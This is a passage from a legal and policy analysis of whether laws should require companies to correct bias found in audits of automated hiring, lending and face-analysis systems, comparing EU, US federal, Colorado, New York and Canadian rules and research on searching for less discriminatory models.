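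Colorado's approach to secrecy is almost the opposite of New York's. The information insurers give the regulator under the statute is confidential, and nobody can use it as evidence in a private lawsuit. An insurer therefore has less reason to hide a bad result than a New York employer does. But policyholders and researchers cannot check whether an insurer has repaired its model, so they have to trust the Division to check.

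### Stopping the system

The AI Act contains two duties that can require firms to take a system out of use, one for developers and one for deployers. The European Commission's *Article 20* applies to "providers", the Act's term for developers. A provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaches the Act must immediately bring it into line, withdraw it, disable it or recall it, "as appropriate". The provider initially chooses among these measures.

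A disparity may point to a breach of the Act, but it does not trigger Article 20 by itself. The Act requires providers to check their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to correct them. A provider that found such a bias and did nothing about it would have to act under Article 20. The provider would not have to act if the disparity had a lawful explanation and the system otherwise met the Act's requirements.

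The European Commission's *Article 26* gives deployers a blunter duty. If they have reason to think that a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, they must tell the provider and the regulator and "shall suspend the use of that system". A well-founded suspicion is enough to require this, without proof. But under the Act the duty applies only if the danger goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the system's purpose, so a deployer still has to judge whether a disparity is that serious.

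Deployers don't have to look for evidence of bias, either. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, allows them to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias under strict safeguards, but adds that this permission "does not create any obligation to conduct such bias detection and correction".

The same amendments postponed Articles 20, 26 and 27, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Articles 20 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed purposes such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices. Article 27 covers only the listed purposes, so it will apply from 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply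 by 2 August 2030 regardless. This exemption could discourage vendors from fixing old systems, because substantially redesigning a hiring tool to reduce a disparity might bring it under the Act, while leaving the disparity alone would not.

The US federal government adopted a stop-use rule for its own systems earlier, and few rules have tied a measured disparity so directly to the withdrawal of a system. The Office of Management and Budget's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 memorandum known as M-24-10, required agencies to test AI that affected people's rights for significant disparities between demographic groups and to mitigate those that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. If an agency could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the AI to make decisions.

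The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21) replaced it in April 2025. The new memorandum still requires agencies to stop using AI in some cases, but it changed the grounds for stopping. Agencies must follow minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and human oversight. If a use does not comply, the agency "must safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document their compliance. M-25-21 also tells agencies to stop using AI if "proper risk mitigation is not possible", so a disparity could still end a system's use. But it sets no level of disparity at which agencies must stop, so the requirement is clearest when an agency has not followed one of the minimum practices.

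An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would seriously obstruct critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. These conditions make it harder for a waiver to become permanent without anyone noticing. But the memorandum creates no rights for members of the public, so they cannot rely on it to challenge a waiver.

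### Giving redress

M-25-21 also requires agencies to give people already affected "timely human review and a chance to appeal any negative impacts, when appropriate". The requirement does not depend on an audit finding, so a person can appeal a single bad decision even if the system treats groups equally.

Appeals are less suited to correcting a disparity. A rejected applicant sees one decision and cannot tell that the tool advances half the men and fewer than a third of the women. If audits triggered redress, the company would have to find the people affected instead of waiting for them to complain.

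Finding the people harmed can be difficult. With equal selection rates, the hiring tool would have advanced 200 more women, but it rejected 700, and the employer cannot tell from the totals which 200 lost out. It could run a corrected tool on all 700 applications and invite the women who now qualify, but only if it has kept their records and still has jobs to offer. Compensation is also hard to divide fairly. If a lost chance were worth $1,000, the employer would owe $200,000. Splitting that equally among the 700 women would give each about $286, which would underpay the 200 who would have advanced and compensate the other 500 for a chance they never had.

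Pay discrimination is easier to remedy, because payroll records show who received less and by how much. The EU's Pay Transparency Directive, adopted in 2023, entitles workers who have suffered it to full back pay. Automated decisions will often be harder to remedy, as in the hiring case, especially where a tool ranks people competing for a limited number of places.

### Five choices behind every duty

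The strength of a duty to remedy depends only partly on the type of response it requires. Lawmakers also have to settle which test finding or threshold triggers the duty, how long the company has to respond, who chooses the measure, who checks it, and what happens if the company does nothing. The Pay Transparency Directive is a good model to study because it addresses all five, though it concerns wages rather than algorithms.

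Employers with at least 100 workers must report their gender pay gaps, including the gap within each category of workers who do the same work or work of equal value. A further duty arises if three conditions are met:

- average pay for men and women in a category differs by at least 5 per cent
- the employer has not justified the difference by objective, gender-neutral criteria
- the employer has not remedied the unjustified difference within six months of reporting it

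Suppose that men in one category earn an average of €20.00 an hour and women €18.80, a gap of 6 per cent of men's pay. The employer reports the gap on 1 March. If longer service accounts for all of it, the employer can justify the gap and need do nothing more. Otherwise, the employer has until 1 September to correct it. If it has not done so by then, it must carry out a joint pay assessment, working with the workers' representatives to find the causes and decide on measures.

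**Trigger.** The 5 per cent threshold is easy to apply. Reaching it starts an inquiry, which the employer can end with a good explanation, and is not itself a finding of unlawful discrimination. A similar rule for hiring tools might start with an impact ratio below 0.8, but it would have to allow for chance. Pay records cover everyone in the category, but a few dozen job applicants may be a poor guide to how a tool treats people in general.

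Most of the other rules are triggered by a judgement, such as an auditor's opinion under the Digital Services Act or a provider's "reason to consider" that its system breaches the AI Act. A judgement can reflect circumstances that a fixed number misses, but a company judging itself may be slow to reach an inconvenient conclusion. A number is harder to dispute, though a company can still influence it, for instance by how it groups its workers or applicants.

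**Deadline.** The system keeps making decisions during the time allowed for repairs. If the hiring tool screens another 2,000 applicants during a six-month grace period, with the same rates and the same mix of men and women, 200 fewer women than men will again advance. But if the deadline is very short, a company may rush out a replacement without testing it. Lawmakers can set separate deadlines for separate steps. The Digital Services Act's one-month limit applies to the implementation report, and a platform may need longer to carry out the measures in it. The AI Act's duty to suspend protects people while the provider investigates, although the deployer has to manage without the system.

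**Who chooses the measure.** The company usually knows most about its own system, but it has a reason to prefer the cheapest change. Canada limits the company's choice by prescribing safeguards in advance, and the Pay Transparency Directive involves workers' representatives. For systems that the European Commission's AI Office supervises directly, the 2026 amendments to the AI Act let a company under investigation offer commitments, which the Office may make binding. If the company breaks them, the Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of the company's average daily income or turnover. The company can therefore propose a technical solution, and the regulator decides whether it is good enough.

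If an employer reports that its ratio has risen from 0.6 to 0.85, someone needs to confirm the result, preferably with data from new applicants. The rules differ on who does this. Under M-25-21, the reviewer of an impact assessment works for the same agency, though not on the team that developed the system. An internal reviewer like this has the best access to the system but the least independence. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* sets out how experts should examine a department's system. Colorado relies on its insurance regulator.

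**What happens by default.** A duty to remedy can determine what happens to a system if a deadline passes and the regulator does not act. Under Local Law 144, a tool with a low impact ratio stays in use until someone acts. In Colorado, an insurer that fails to comply faces fines, an order to stop or the loss of its licence only if the regulator decides to impose them. M-25-21 instead requires an agency to stop using a non-compliant system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The default matters most where enforcement is weak. A regulator that waits for complaints, as New York's did, will rarely stop a system that is allowed to run until someone objects. If a system has to stop unless someone approves its continued use, the company has a reason to seek approval promptly, though an official still has to catch companies that carry on without it.

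The table compares the rules on these five choices. The entry for the Algorithmic Accountability Act describes the 2022 and 2023 bills.

| Rule and main response | Trigger | Deadline | Who chooses the measure | Who checks it | Default if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 37(6): explain | Audit opinion that is not positive | One month for the report | Platform | European Commission and the next annual auditor | Platform must give reasons; the Commission can act on a breach |
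| AI Act, Article 27: plan | First use of a covered system | Before use | Deployer | Regulator receives the results | Use can go ahead without approval |
| Canada's Directive: apply safeguards | Impact level from the questionnaire | Before production | Directive prescribes safeguards for each level | Peer reviewers at higher levels | No automatic stop for a disparity |
| Algorithmic Accountability Act bills: try to mitigate | Likely serious harm with significant consequences for a consumer | "Timely", with no fixed period | Company | Federal Trade Commission | Company records the harm and its reasons for leaving it |
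| Colorado insurance statute and regulation: remedy | Unfair discrimination, found for race through the Division's tests | "Reasonable period", with no number of days in the regulation | Insurer | Division of Insurance | Regulator can impose sanctions, up to loss of licence |
| AI Act, Article 20: correct or withdraw | Reason to think the system breaches the Act | Immediately | Provider | Regulator | Regulator can order correction or withdrawal |
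| AI Act, Article 26: suspend | Reason to think use may present a risk | Without undue delay | Fixed: suspension | Provider and regulator | System stays out of use |
| M-25-21: stop | Failure to follow a minimum practice | 365 days from April 2025 to document compliance | Fixed: stop, unless the chief AI officer grants a waiver | Reviewer inside the agency; Office of Management and Budget | Agency must stop using the AI |
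| Pay Transparency Directive: remedy the gap | Unjustified pay gap of at least 5 per cent | Six months from the report | Employer, then employer with workers' representatives | Workers' representatives and public authorities | Joint pay assessment |

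## The argument for making remedy mandatory

The case for a mandatory remedy step rests on five premises:

1. An assessment gives the firm knowledge that affected people lack.
2. Publishing the result does not reliably lead the firm to correct the system.
3. The firm can correct the system more cheaply than anyone else can.
4. Continuing to use a system after a documented finding is worse than continuing in ignorance.
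5. A duty to act will not discourage testing by more than it increases correction.

If all five premises hold, a law that requires only measurement lets a company do nothing about a disparity it knows about and could reduce. The last premise is the hardest to establish, because a remedy requirement that deterred companies from testing could leave more disparities in place than no requirement would.

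Civil rights groups and legal scholars hold versions of this view but ask for different things. In June 2024 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US advocacy group, published a scorecard for judging AI bills. Under its standards, a deployer that discovers bias must pause the system until it can mitigate the bias, or decommission the system if it can't. The deployer must also report a failed audit to regulators. In *Algorithmic Bias and Accountability*, Goodman, a law professor at Pepperdine University, applies the scorecard to New York's Local Law 144 and finds that the law sets no consequences for a failed audit. Goodman then advises employers to train their tools, audit them, adjust them, and only then deploy them, but doesn't propose a statute requiring this.

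Chiraag Bains, a civil rights lawyer who served in the Biden White House, argues for broader liability in Brookings' *The legal doctrine that will be key to preventing AI discrimination*. He asks Congress for a disparate impact law covering any use of AI that affects people's rights and opportunities. People could then sue over unjustified disparate effects, whether or not anyone had audited the system. Only EPIC's proposal ties a duty to what an audit finds.

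### What the firm knows and the applicant doesn't

A rejected applicant cannot see the thousands of decisions that an assessment covers. Goodman, drawing on the legal scholar Ifeoma Ajunwa, describes further obstacles. A hiring system can discard applications without keeping a record, and companies can use trade secrecy to stop outsiders from examining the software. Employers also tend to automate rejections, while a person usually looks at the candidates who advance, so it is possible that nobody at the company has read the rejected applications.

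Outsiders can learn more about mortgages, because US lenders have to report data on their applications. In 2021 The Markup, a news organisation, found that lenders were 80 per cent more likely to reject Black applicants, and 40 per cent more likely to reject Latino applicants, than white applicants who looked similar on paper. But the lenders used proprietary underwriting software, as the Brookings article points out, and applicants could not see how it worked. A lender could test which part of its own model produced the gap, which The Markup could not do.

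The company's advantage is limited. Many of New York's published audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, so those employers had incomplete data too. Collecting the missing data creates what Goodman calls a double bind, in which applicants who want protection from biased software must hand over sensitive information and let the employer keep it.

A company also cannot always share what it learns. Goodman gives the example of an agency with only two managers of colour, whose salaries range from $105,000 to $125,000. Publishing that range would reveal what each of them earns, while the same range for 100 white managers would reveal nobody's salary. Even under a law that favours openness, some findings about small groups will therefore stay with the company or with a regulator that can keep them confidential.

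### Whether publicity is enough

The best evidence that publicity can replace a legal duty comes from software that guesses whether a face is male or female. The Gender Shades researchers tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii in May 2017. They sent the results to the companies that December and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018. The products made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, but no law required the companies to act.

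For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. Error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The table gives the difference in error rate, in percentage points, between each product's worst-served and best-served groups.

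| Company | Named in the first audit | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

The companies closed the gap without making the software worse for anyone. Overall error fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points, and the error rate for lighter-skinned men barely changed.

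The comparison with Amazon and Kairos suggests that being named made a difference, though it is not a controlled experiment. Nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they may have been improving as well. Amazon's later record strengthens the case. It released a new version after *Actionable Auditing* named it, and *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) found that its gap had shrunk to 0.5 points by October 2019. *Saving Face* used different photographs from *Actionable Auditing*, so the two figures for Amazon are not strictly comparable. On the *Saving Face* photographs, Clarifai, which no public audit had named, had a gap of 19.1 points.

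But the improvement was narrow. Raji and colleagues tested the same products on other tasks, using pictures of 80 celebrities, 20 from each of four groups defined by sex and skin colour. One task was to guess a person's age to within eight years. Microsoft's accuracy differed by 29.5 percentage points between the best-served and worst-served groups, and Amazon's by 29.1. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only the tasks that public audits have covered. Age may also be harder to guess, since Amazon's product was right only 58 per cent of the time, so the gap may have cost more to close. Either way, both companies had almost eliminated a disparity in one feature but were still selling another with a large one.

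IBM's response also shows why someone outside the firm has to check a correction. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women on its own replica of the test, but Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 per cent. IBM had counted only cases where its software was at least 99 per cent confident of the answer. A customer who relied on IBM's figure would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

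Companies have also made voluntary corrections outside face analysis. Twitter used an algorithm to crop photographs for previews, and outside researchers and its own staff confirmed that it favoured white faces. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that Twitter acknowledged the problem and stopped using the algorithm for most previews.

Correction was likely in these cases for several reasons that often don't apply in hiring and lending. Anyone could buy access to the face-analysis products, submit photographs and check the results. Outsiders usually cannot run thousands of applicants through an employer's screening tool. Even if they could, they would have no correct answers to check the results against, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done in the job.

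The companies also had commercial reasons to correct their products. Errors made the face-analysis products worse, and being named alongside two competitors gave each company a reason not to be the last to improve. With a hiring tool, however, the customer is the employer, who may not regard a disparity as a fault if the people hired perform well. Rejected applicants are not customers, so they can't take their business to another vendor.

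Legal risk matters too. IBM and Microsoft could announce their corrections as product improvements, but an employer that announced a fairer hiring tool would be telling the people it had already rejected that the old one was less fair, and some of them might use that admission in court.

Public attention is also scarce. *The New York Times* covered an audit of famous companies, in a new field, with a striking result, but a bias audit law can produce hundreds of tables a year, many for tools few people have heard of. New York's published audits don't record what employers did about low impact ratios. This evidence supports the premise, which is only that publicity is unreliable.

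### Who can correct the system most cheaply

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. For most automated systems, that is one of the companies that build or use them. A vendor of hiring software can retrain its model or remove a factor such as employment gaps. Applicants can only respond individually, for example by disguising a gap on their CVs, and a regulator would first have to learn how the model works.

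The vendor can also spread the cost across its customers. If retraining a model costs $500,000 and 200 employers use it, the correction costs $2,500 per employer, which is less than most of them would pay to commission their own repair.

This example supports a duty on the developer more than on the deployer, but many laws place their duties on the deployer. An employer that licenses a tool may be able to change the cut-off score, interview more people or cancel the contract, but it usually can't retrain the model. The vendor may not know how each employer uses the scores or how the people hired perform. If only one of them has the duty, it will sometimes lack the means to comply.

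Correcting a system can be expensive even for the firm that can do it at the lowest cost. Amazon, despite its many engineers, could not remove every cause of bias from its experimental hiring algorithm. Some disparities begin in unequal schooling or pay, which no vendor can change. How strongly a firm's cost advantage supports mandatory remedy therefore depends on how often a fairer model of similar quality exists, which researchers have tested directly.

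A correction can also be easy for the company because the burden falls on other people. IBM assembled a dataset called Diversity in Faces from photographs on Flickr, meant to make face analysis work for more kinds of people. Raji and colleagues point out that neither the people pictured nor the users who posted the photographs had agreed to their use in a facial recognition dataset. Under a legal duty based only on the size of the gap in performance between groups, this would count as a success.

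### Continuing after a finding

Suppose two employers use the same tool, and it gives women an impact ratio of 0.6 at both. The first employer has never tested the tool, while the second has an audit report on file and changes nothing. The women they reject suffer the same harm, but the second employer had a clear opportunity to prevent it. Most people would judge that employer more harshly, and the law often treats a wrong as worse when it is done knowingly.

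Bains argues that if a company knows its system causes disparities and keeps using it, a court might infer that the company intends them. The claim would then become one of disparate treatment, to which business necessity is no defence.

A court would not necessarily draw that inference. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court upheld a state law that gave veterans preference for public jobs, even though the preference overwhelmingly benefited men and legislators could easily have foreseen this. The Court held that discriminatory purpose means choosing a policy because of its effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. *Feeney* was a constitutional case about a legislature, but it suggests that an audit report in a company's files would be evidence of intent but not enough to prove it.

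The moral argument also needs a qualification, because a disparity may have a good explanation. A company that investigates a low ratio, concludes that the tool is justified and has no fairer substitute, and keeps using it has behaved better than a company that never looked. Receiving a finding and leaving it unexamined seems worse than ignorance. The argument is therefore a strong reason to require companies to investigate and give a reasoned response, but a weaker reason to require them to eliminate every disparity they find.

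Taken too far, the premise also encourages companies to know as little as possible, since the law would blame them only for what they know. Ajunwa, whose work Goodman discusses, builds on David Oppenheimer's theory of negligent discrimination to argue that any duty of care an employer owes should include a duty to audit its automated hiring systems. An employer that failed to test them would then be at fault for not knowing.

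### Why a company might avoid testing

In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial. Lawyers can keep some of their advice to a company confidential, but not the underlying facts, such as how many men and women a tool selected. An internal audit can therefore become evidence against the company that commissioned it.

In a disparate impact claim, an impact ratio helps the applicant prove the effect, but records of attempted corrections can be more damaging to the company. For example, a developer might build two versions of a tool that predict job performance equally well. The first gives women an impact ratio of 0.6 and the second 0.85, but the company keeps the first because it is already installed. An applicant who obtains those records has evidence that a less discriminatory alternative existed and that the company refused to use it. A more thorough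 search for a remedy therefore produces stronger evidence against a company that then does nothing.

A duty to remedy adds to this deterrent. Whether the duty does more good than harm depends on a simple product:

corrections = firms that test × share of tests that find a disparity × share of those findings that firms correct

If 60 of 100 firms test voluntarily, 40 per cent of the tests find a disparity, and firms correct a quarter of what they find, there will be 60 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 6 corrections. If a new duty raised the share corrected to 80 per cent but made 20 firms stop testing, there would be 40 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 12.8 corrections, about twice as many. The duty would still increase the number of corrections as long as at least 19 firms kept testing.

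The answer changes if firms were already correcting most of what they found. If they corrected 70 per cent, the original 60 firms would make 60 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 16.8 corrections. A duty that raised the share to 80 per cent would then reduce corrections to 16.6 if the number of firms testing fell only from 60 to 52. These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to obtain because companies seldom disclose tests that they don't have to publish. The calculation also assumes that the firms that stop testing are typical, but those that expect bad results have the most reason to stop, so the loss could be greater than calculated.

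A law can avoid part of this problem by requiring the test as well as the remedy. A company then can't lawfully stay ignorant by not testing, but it may still be able to decide that the law doesn't apply to it. As Goodman notes, New York leaves that judgement to employers, and most of those that replied to researchers said they were not covered.

Selbst, in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, explains why stricter wording will not fully prevent this. The people who build a system have information and expertise that nobody else has, so the company will always have some discretion over what it examines and records, and regulation needs its willing cooperation. The company's desire to avoid liability and make a profit affects how it uses that discretion. Selbst considers outside assessors only a partial solution because they are likely to depend on the industry for their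 income and reputation.

Selbst still favours assessments. They may do little in the short term to make companies consider social effects early in a project, but lawmakers can learn how companies make decisions from even imperfect documentation, and industry habits may change over time. Requiring a remedy could make that documentation less useful. If a candid sentence in an assessment can force a company to withdraw a product, its lawyers have a reason to remove the sentence. This is an argument for a proportionate first response, such as an investigation, because a company has less to fear from recording a problem if it only has to investigate it.

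In a 2026 report for the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of US civil rights groups, Bains seems to reach the opposite conclusion about incentives, arguing that disparate impact liability encourages developers to test and adjust their systems. Both effects are real because they come from different kinds of rule. Disparate impact liability applies whether or not the company knew about the effect, so a company that doesn't test may still lose in court and has a reason to find the problem first. A duty triggered by a finding applies only to companies that have tested, so on its own it favours those that haven't. A remedy step therefore works better alongside compulsory testing or liability that doesn't depend on knowledge.

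That liability has weakened at the federal level. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the main US rules on consumer credit, amended Regulation B, its rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, the amendment removed the "effects test" and stated that the Act does not recognise disparate impact liability. It took effect on 21 July. The following month, Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing such claims.

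Lenders still face some of the risk. The National Consumer Law Center's guide for consumer lawyers, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, explains that borrowers can still bring disparate impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and over other loans under some state laws. Courts may also reject the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to overturn the new rule, and *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a second challenge that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed on 29 October.

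The federal retreat has made a bad test result less likely to lead to a penalty. Companies therefore have less reason to avoid testing, but also less reason to correct the problems they find, which makes a specific duty to correct them more important.

### Protecting companies that test and correct

In 1996 Congress addressed lenders' fear of testing by creating a legal privilege for voluntary "self-tests", on condition that lenders correct any possible violations (Federal Reserve Board, 1997). The current terms are in section 1002.15 of Regulation B, *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* (CFPB). If a lender meets these terms, neither a government agency nor an applicant can obtain the test results or use them to prove a violation of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

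The duty to correct begins when a test shows that a violation is "more likely than not", even if no court has found one. Correcting the problem is not an admission of guilt. The lender must identify the policy or practice that is the likely cause, assess how far the problem extends, and take action reasonably likely to remedy both cause and effect. At a minimum, it needs a plan and a way to show progress. Suitable measures include changing a lending policy, retraining staff, offering a loan to someone the lender wrongly refused, and paying compensation. A court can inspect the results privately and decide for itself whether the lender's response is adequate.

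The privilege thus combines mitigation with redress for only those applicants whom the test itself identifies. If a lender's testers, posing as customers, discover that a branch treats Black customers worse, the lender must deal with the cause but need not search its loan files for real customers who suffered.

The privilege would not cover most audits of a lending model, because they would be statistical analyses of existing loan files, which it expressly excludes. It covers only tests that create information the lender could not get from its existing records. The standard example is a pair of testers with similar finances but different races. A lender might qualify by running matched pairs of fictitious applications through its model. But applications that differ only in race would not reveal a disparity that arises because the model relies on something like credit history, which differs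 between groups.

Regulators chose this narrow definition. The statute, *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* in the U.S. Code, allows for self-tests of "any aspect of a credit transaction" and leaves regulators to define the term. When the Federal Reserve proposed its definition, the trade publication BankersOnline objected that it confined the privilege to mystery shopping and left all compliance audits open to government examiners. The Federal Reserve had asked whether a broader privilege would encourage more self-correction or keep needed information from enforcement agencies. Anyone who wants to extend the privilege to algorithms faces the same question.

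A lender can't get credit for openness and keep the privilege, because it loses the privilege if it voluntarily discloses any part of its results to the public. The privilege also doesn't apply in a lawsuit brought only under state law, which matters more now that more disparate impact claims are brought under state law.

The 2026 amendment raises another doubt. The privilege protects tests designed to measure compliance with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. If the Act does not forbid unjustified effects, as the CFPB now says, a test for such effects may no longer qualify. Even if the test did qualify, a disparity alone would not be a likely violation, so the lender could keep the result secret without correcting anything.

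The US Environmental Protection Agency offers companies lower penalties instead of secrecy. Under its 2000 audit policy, a company that finds a violation through a systematic audit, reports it within 21 days and generally corrects it within 60 can avoid all of the penalty based on the violation's seriousness. If it meets every condition except systematic discovery, the reduction is 75 per cent. The agency can still recover whatever the company gained by breaking the law. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that cause serious actual harm.

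The EPA's approach suits a remedy step because the regulator learns what went wrong and can check the correction. It is less reassuring to employers, who fear private lawsuits as well as regulatory penalties, because the policy doesn't prevent those lawsuits. Colorado's 2024 AI law took a related approach, with a defence for companies that found and corrected their own violations.

Both schemes show that lawmakers can make protection conditional on correction, but neither is good evidence that companies test more as a result. Regulation B requires lenders to keep records of their self-tests, but not to publish how many they run. The EPA can count the violations that companies disclose, but some of those companies would have carried out the same audits without the policy.

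The protections in Regulation B and the EPA's policy could not simply be extended to compulsory audits, because both reward companies for doing more than they must. Regulation B excludes data collection that the law requires, and the EPA's policy excludes violations found through legally required monitoring. A law that required audits would need its own protection. For example, it could bar the use of an audit in private lawsuits while the company corrected the problem on a schedule the regulator had approved.

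That protection would disadvantage the people affected, because an applicant who could not use the audit would have to prove the disparity again without the company's data. The argument for a remedy started from this same disadvantage. Regulation B reduces it slightly by letting applicants obtain the test results to help determine the penalty or remedy after a court has found a violation or the lender has admitted one.

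## Whether a less discriminatory system can usually be found

A duty to correct a disparity is reasonable only if companies can usually correct it. Amazon's engineers could not fully repair their experimental hiring algorithm, and if most companies were in that position, a duty to correct would amount to a ban. But machine learning research suggests that companies can often find a somewhat fairer model if they look for one. Large improvements are less certain, and the result depends heavily on how much accuracy the company must give up.

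### Equally accurate models that select different people

Many models can predict equally well overall and still differ in whom they select, because they make their mistakes about different people. Researchers call this model multiplicity. Imagine that five men and five women apply for a loan, and that three of the men and three of the women would repay it. Two models each judge eight of the ten applicants correctly:

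- Model A wrongly approves one man and wrongly rejects one woman. It approves four men and two women, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5.
- Model B wrongly approves one man and wrongly rejects another man. It approves three men and three women, so the ratio is 1.

A lender that compared only accuracy would have no reason to prefer Model B and might never notice that Model A approves half as many women as men.

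In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) worked out when a model with no disparity is mathematically possible. They measure a model's utility as the share of good applicants it approves minus the share of bad applicants it approves, so a perfect model scores 1. The second share can be weighted to make wrong approvals count for more or less, but here the weight is 1.

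Take two groups of 1,000 applicants, in which 500 of the first group and 400 of the second would repay. A perfect model approves exactly those people, which leaves a gap of ten percentage points. The cheapest way to close the gap is to approve another 100 people from the second group who would not repay. There are 1,100 such people in the two groups together, so utility falls by 100 / 1,100, or 0.09:

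highest utility with equal selection rates = 1 − 0.09 = 0.91

Any model that scores 0.91 or less therefore has an alternative with no disparity that is at least as useful. Real models often score much lower. One that approves 80 per cent of the good applicants and 20 per cent of the bad ones scores 0.6.

This result refutes the argument that a fairer model must always be less accurate. But it doesn't show that a company could build the fairer model, because the calculation assumes someone already knows who will repay. Laufer and colleagues warn that some combinations of accuracy and fairness that are possible on paper may be impossible for any realistic model to achieve.

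They also examined the complaint that a search could go on forever. Determining whether any fairer model exists is an NP-complete problem, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly. However, a company with full information about its applicants could efficiently get very close to the fairest possible model. The difficulty of the search is therefore a good excuse only if the law demands the single fairest model rather than a significant improvement.

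### From multiplicity to a duty to search

Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, argue that multiplicity should change what the law expects of companies. Their reasoning has six steps:

1. For almost any prediction task, many models are about equally accurate.
2. These models make different errors, so their disparities differ. Unless a company has happened on the fairest of them, a fairer one exists.
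3. Developers who look only at performance are unlikely to come across it.
4. Developers can search more easily than applicants can, because they hold the data and already build and compare many models.
5. A disparity is not necessary to a business that could have avoided it, with reasonable effort, by using an equally accurate model.
6. Companies should therefore make a reasonable search before they use a model with a disparity, and adopt the fairer model if they find one.

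The proposal covers employment, housing and credit. *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), a longer law review article by the same team, suggests two ways to create the duty. Courts could require a company to prove that it made a reasonable search when it justifies its model at the second stage of a disparate impact claim, or lawmakers could write the duty into new rules on algorithms.

The first route would move the burden of producing an alternative at the third stage, which now falls mainly on the person who sues. This has some precedent, since soon after *Griggs* a federal appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* that an employer could not prove business necessity if an acceptable alternative with less racial impact existed, and other appeals courts followed. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court remarked in passing that the worker could show an alternative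 after the employer had justified its practice. That order became standard, and Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. When Black and colleagues proposed their duty, no court had ruled on it. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion, under which workers need firmer proof of an alternative, makes the first route harder in federal enforcement. New legislation would not depend on how courts divide the burden of proof.

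The argument depends mostly on its second step, which is weaker than it first appears. A fairer model may exist but be only slightly fairer, or too expensive to find. Black and colleagues accept that large gains are not guaranteed, because a model that makes few errors leaves little room to redistribute them, developers cannot know in advance which changes will help most, and some searches will cost more than a company can afford. The argument supports a duty to look for a fairer model and use it, but not a duty to reach a fixed impact ratio whatever the search finds.

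### How a search works

Before a developer builds any alternatives, it should choose a measure of disparity, a measure of performance and the largest loss of performance it will accept. It then divides its past records into three parts. It uses the first to train models, the second to compare them and the third for a final test. The developer can produce a range of candidates by changing:

- **features**, for example by removing a factor that adds little accuracy but a lot of disparity
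- **training weights**, so that some past records count for more than others
- **settings**, such as how complex the model may become, or the random numbers that start its training
- **thresholds**, such as the score at which the lender approves a loan
- **the target**, meaning the outcome the model predicts

The choice of what to predict can matter most. The hospital software that underestimated Black patients' needs was predicting health care costs, and adjusting its settings would not have made cost a good measure of illness. Using race or sex to guide any of these changes raises a separate legal question, which is part of the objection that a duty to act goes too far.

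The developer next plots each candidate's accuracy against its disparity. A lender might end up with these four:

| Model | Accuracy | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 80.0% | 0.70 |
| Candidate 1 | 79.8% | 0.78 |
| Candidate 2 | 79.5% | 0.75 |
| Candidate 3 | 78.6% | 0.91 |

The lender can discard Candidate 2, because Candidate 1 is both more accurate and fairer. The other three form a frontier, along which the lender can gain fairness only by giving up accuracy. It will choose Candidate 1 if it accepts a loss of half a percentage point, and it can choose Candidate 3 if it accepts a point and a half. If it accepts no loss, it will keep the current model and can truthfully report that it searched and found nothing.

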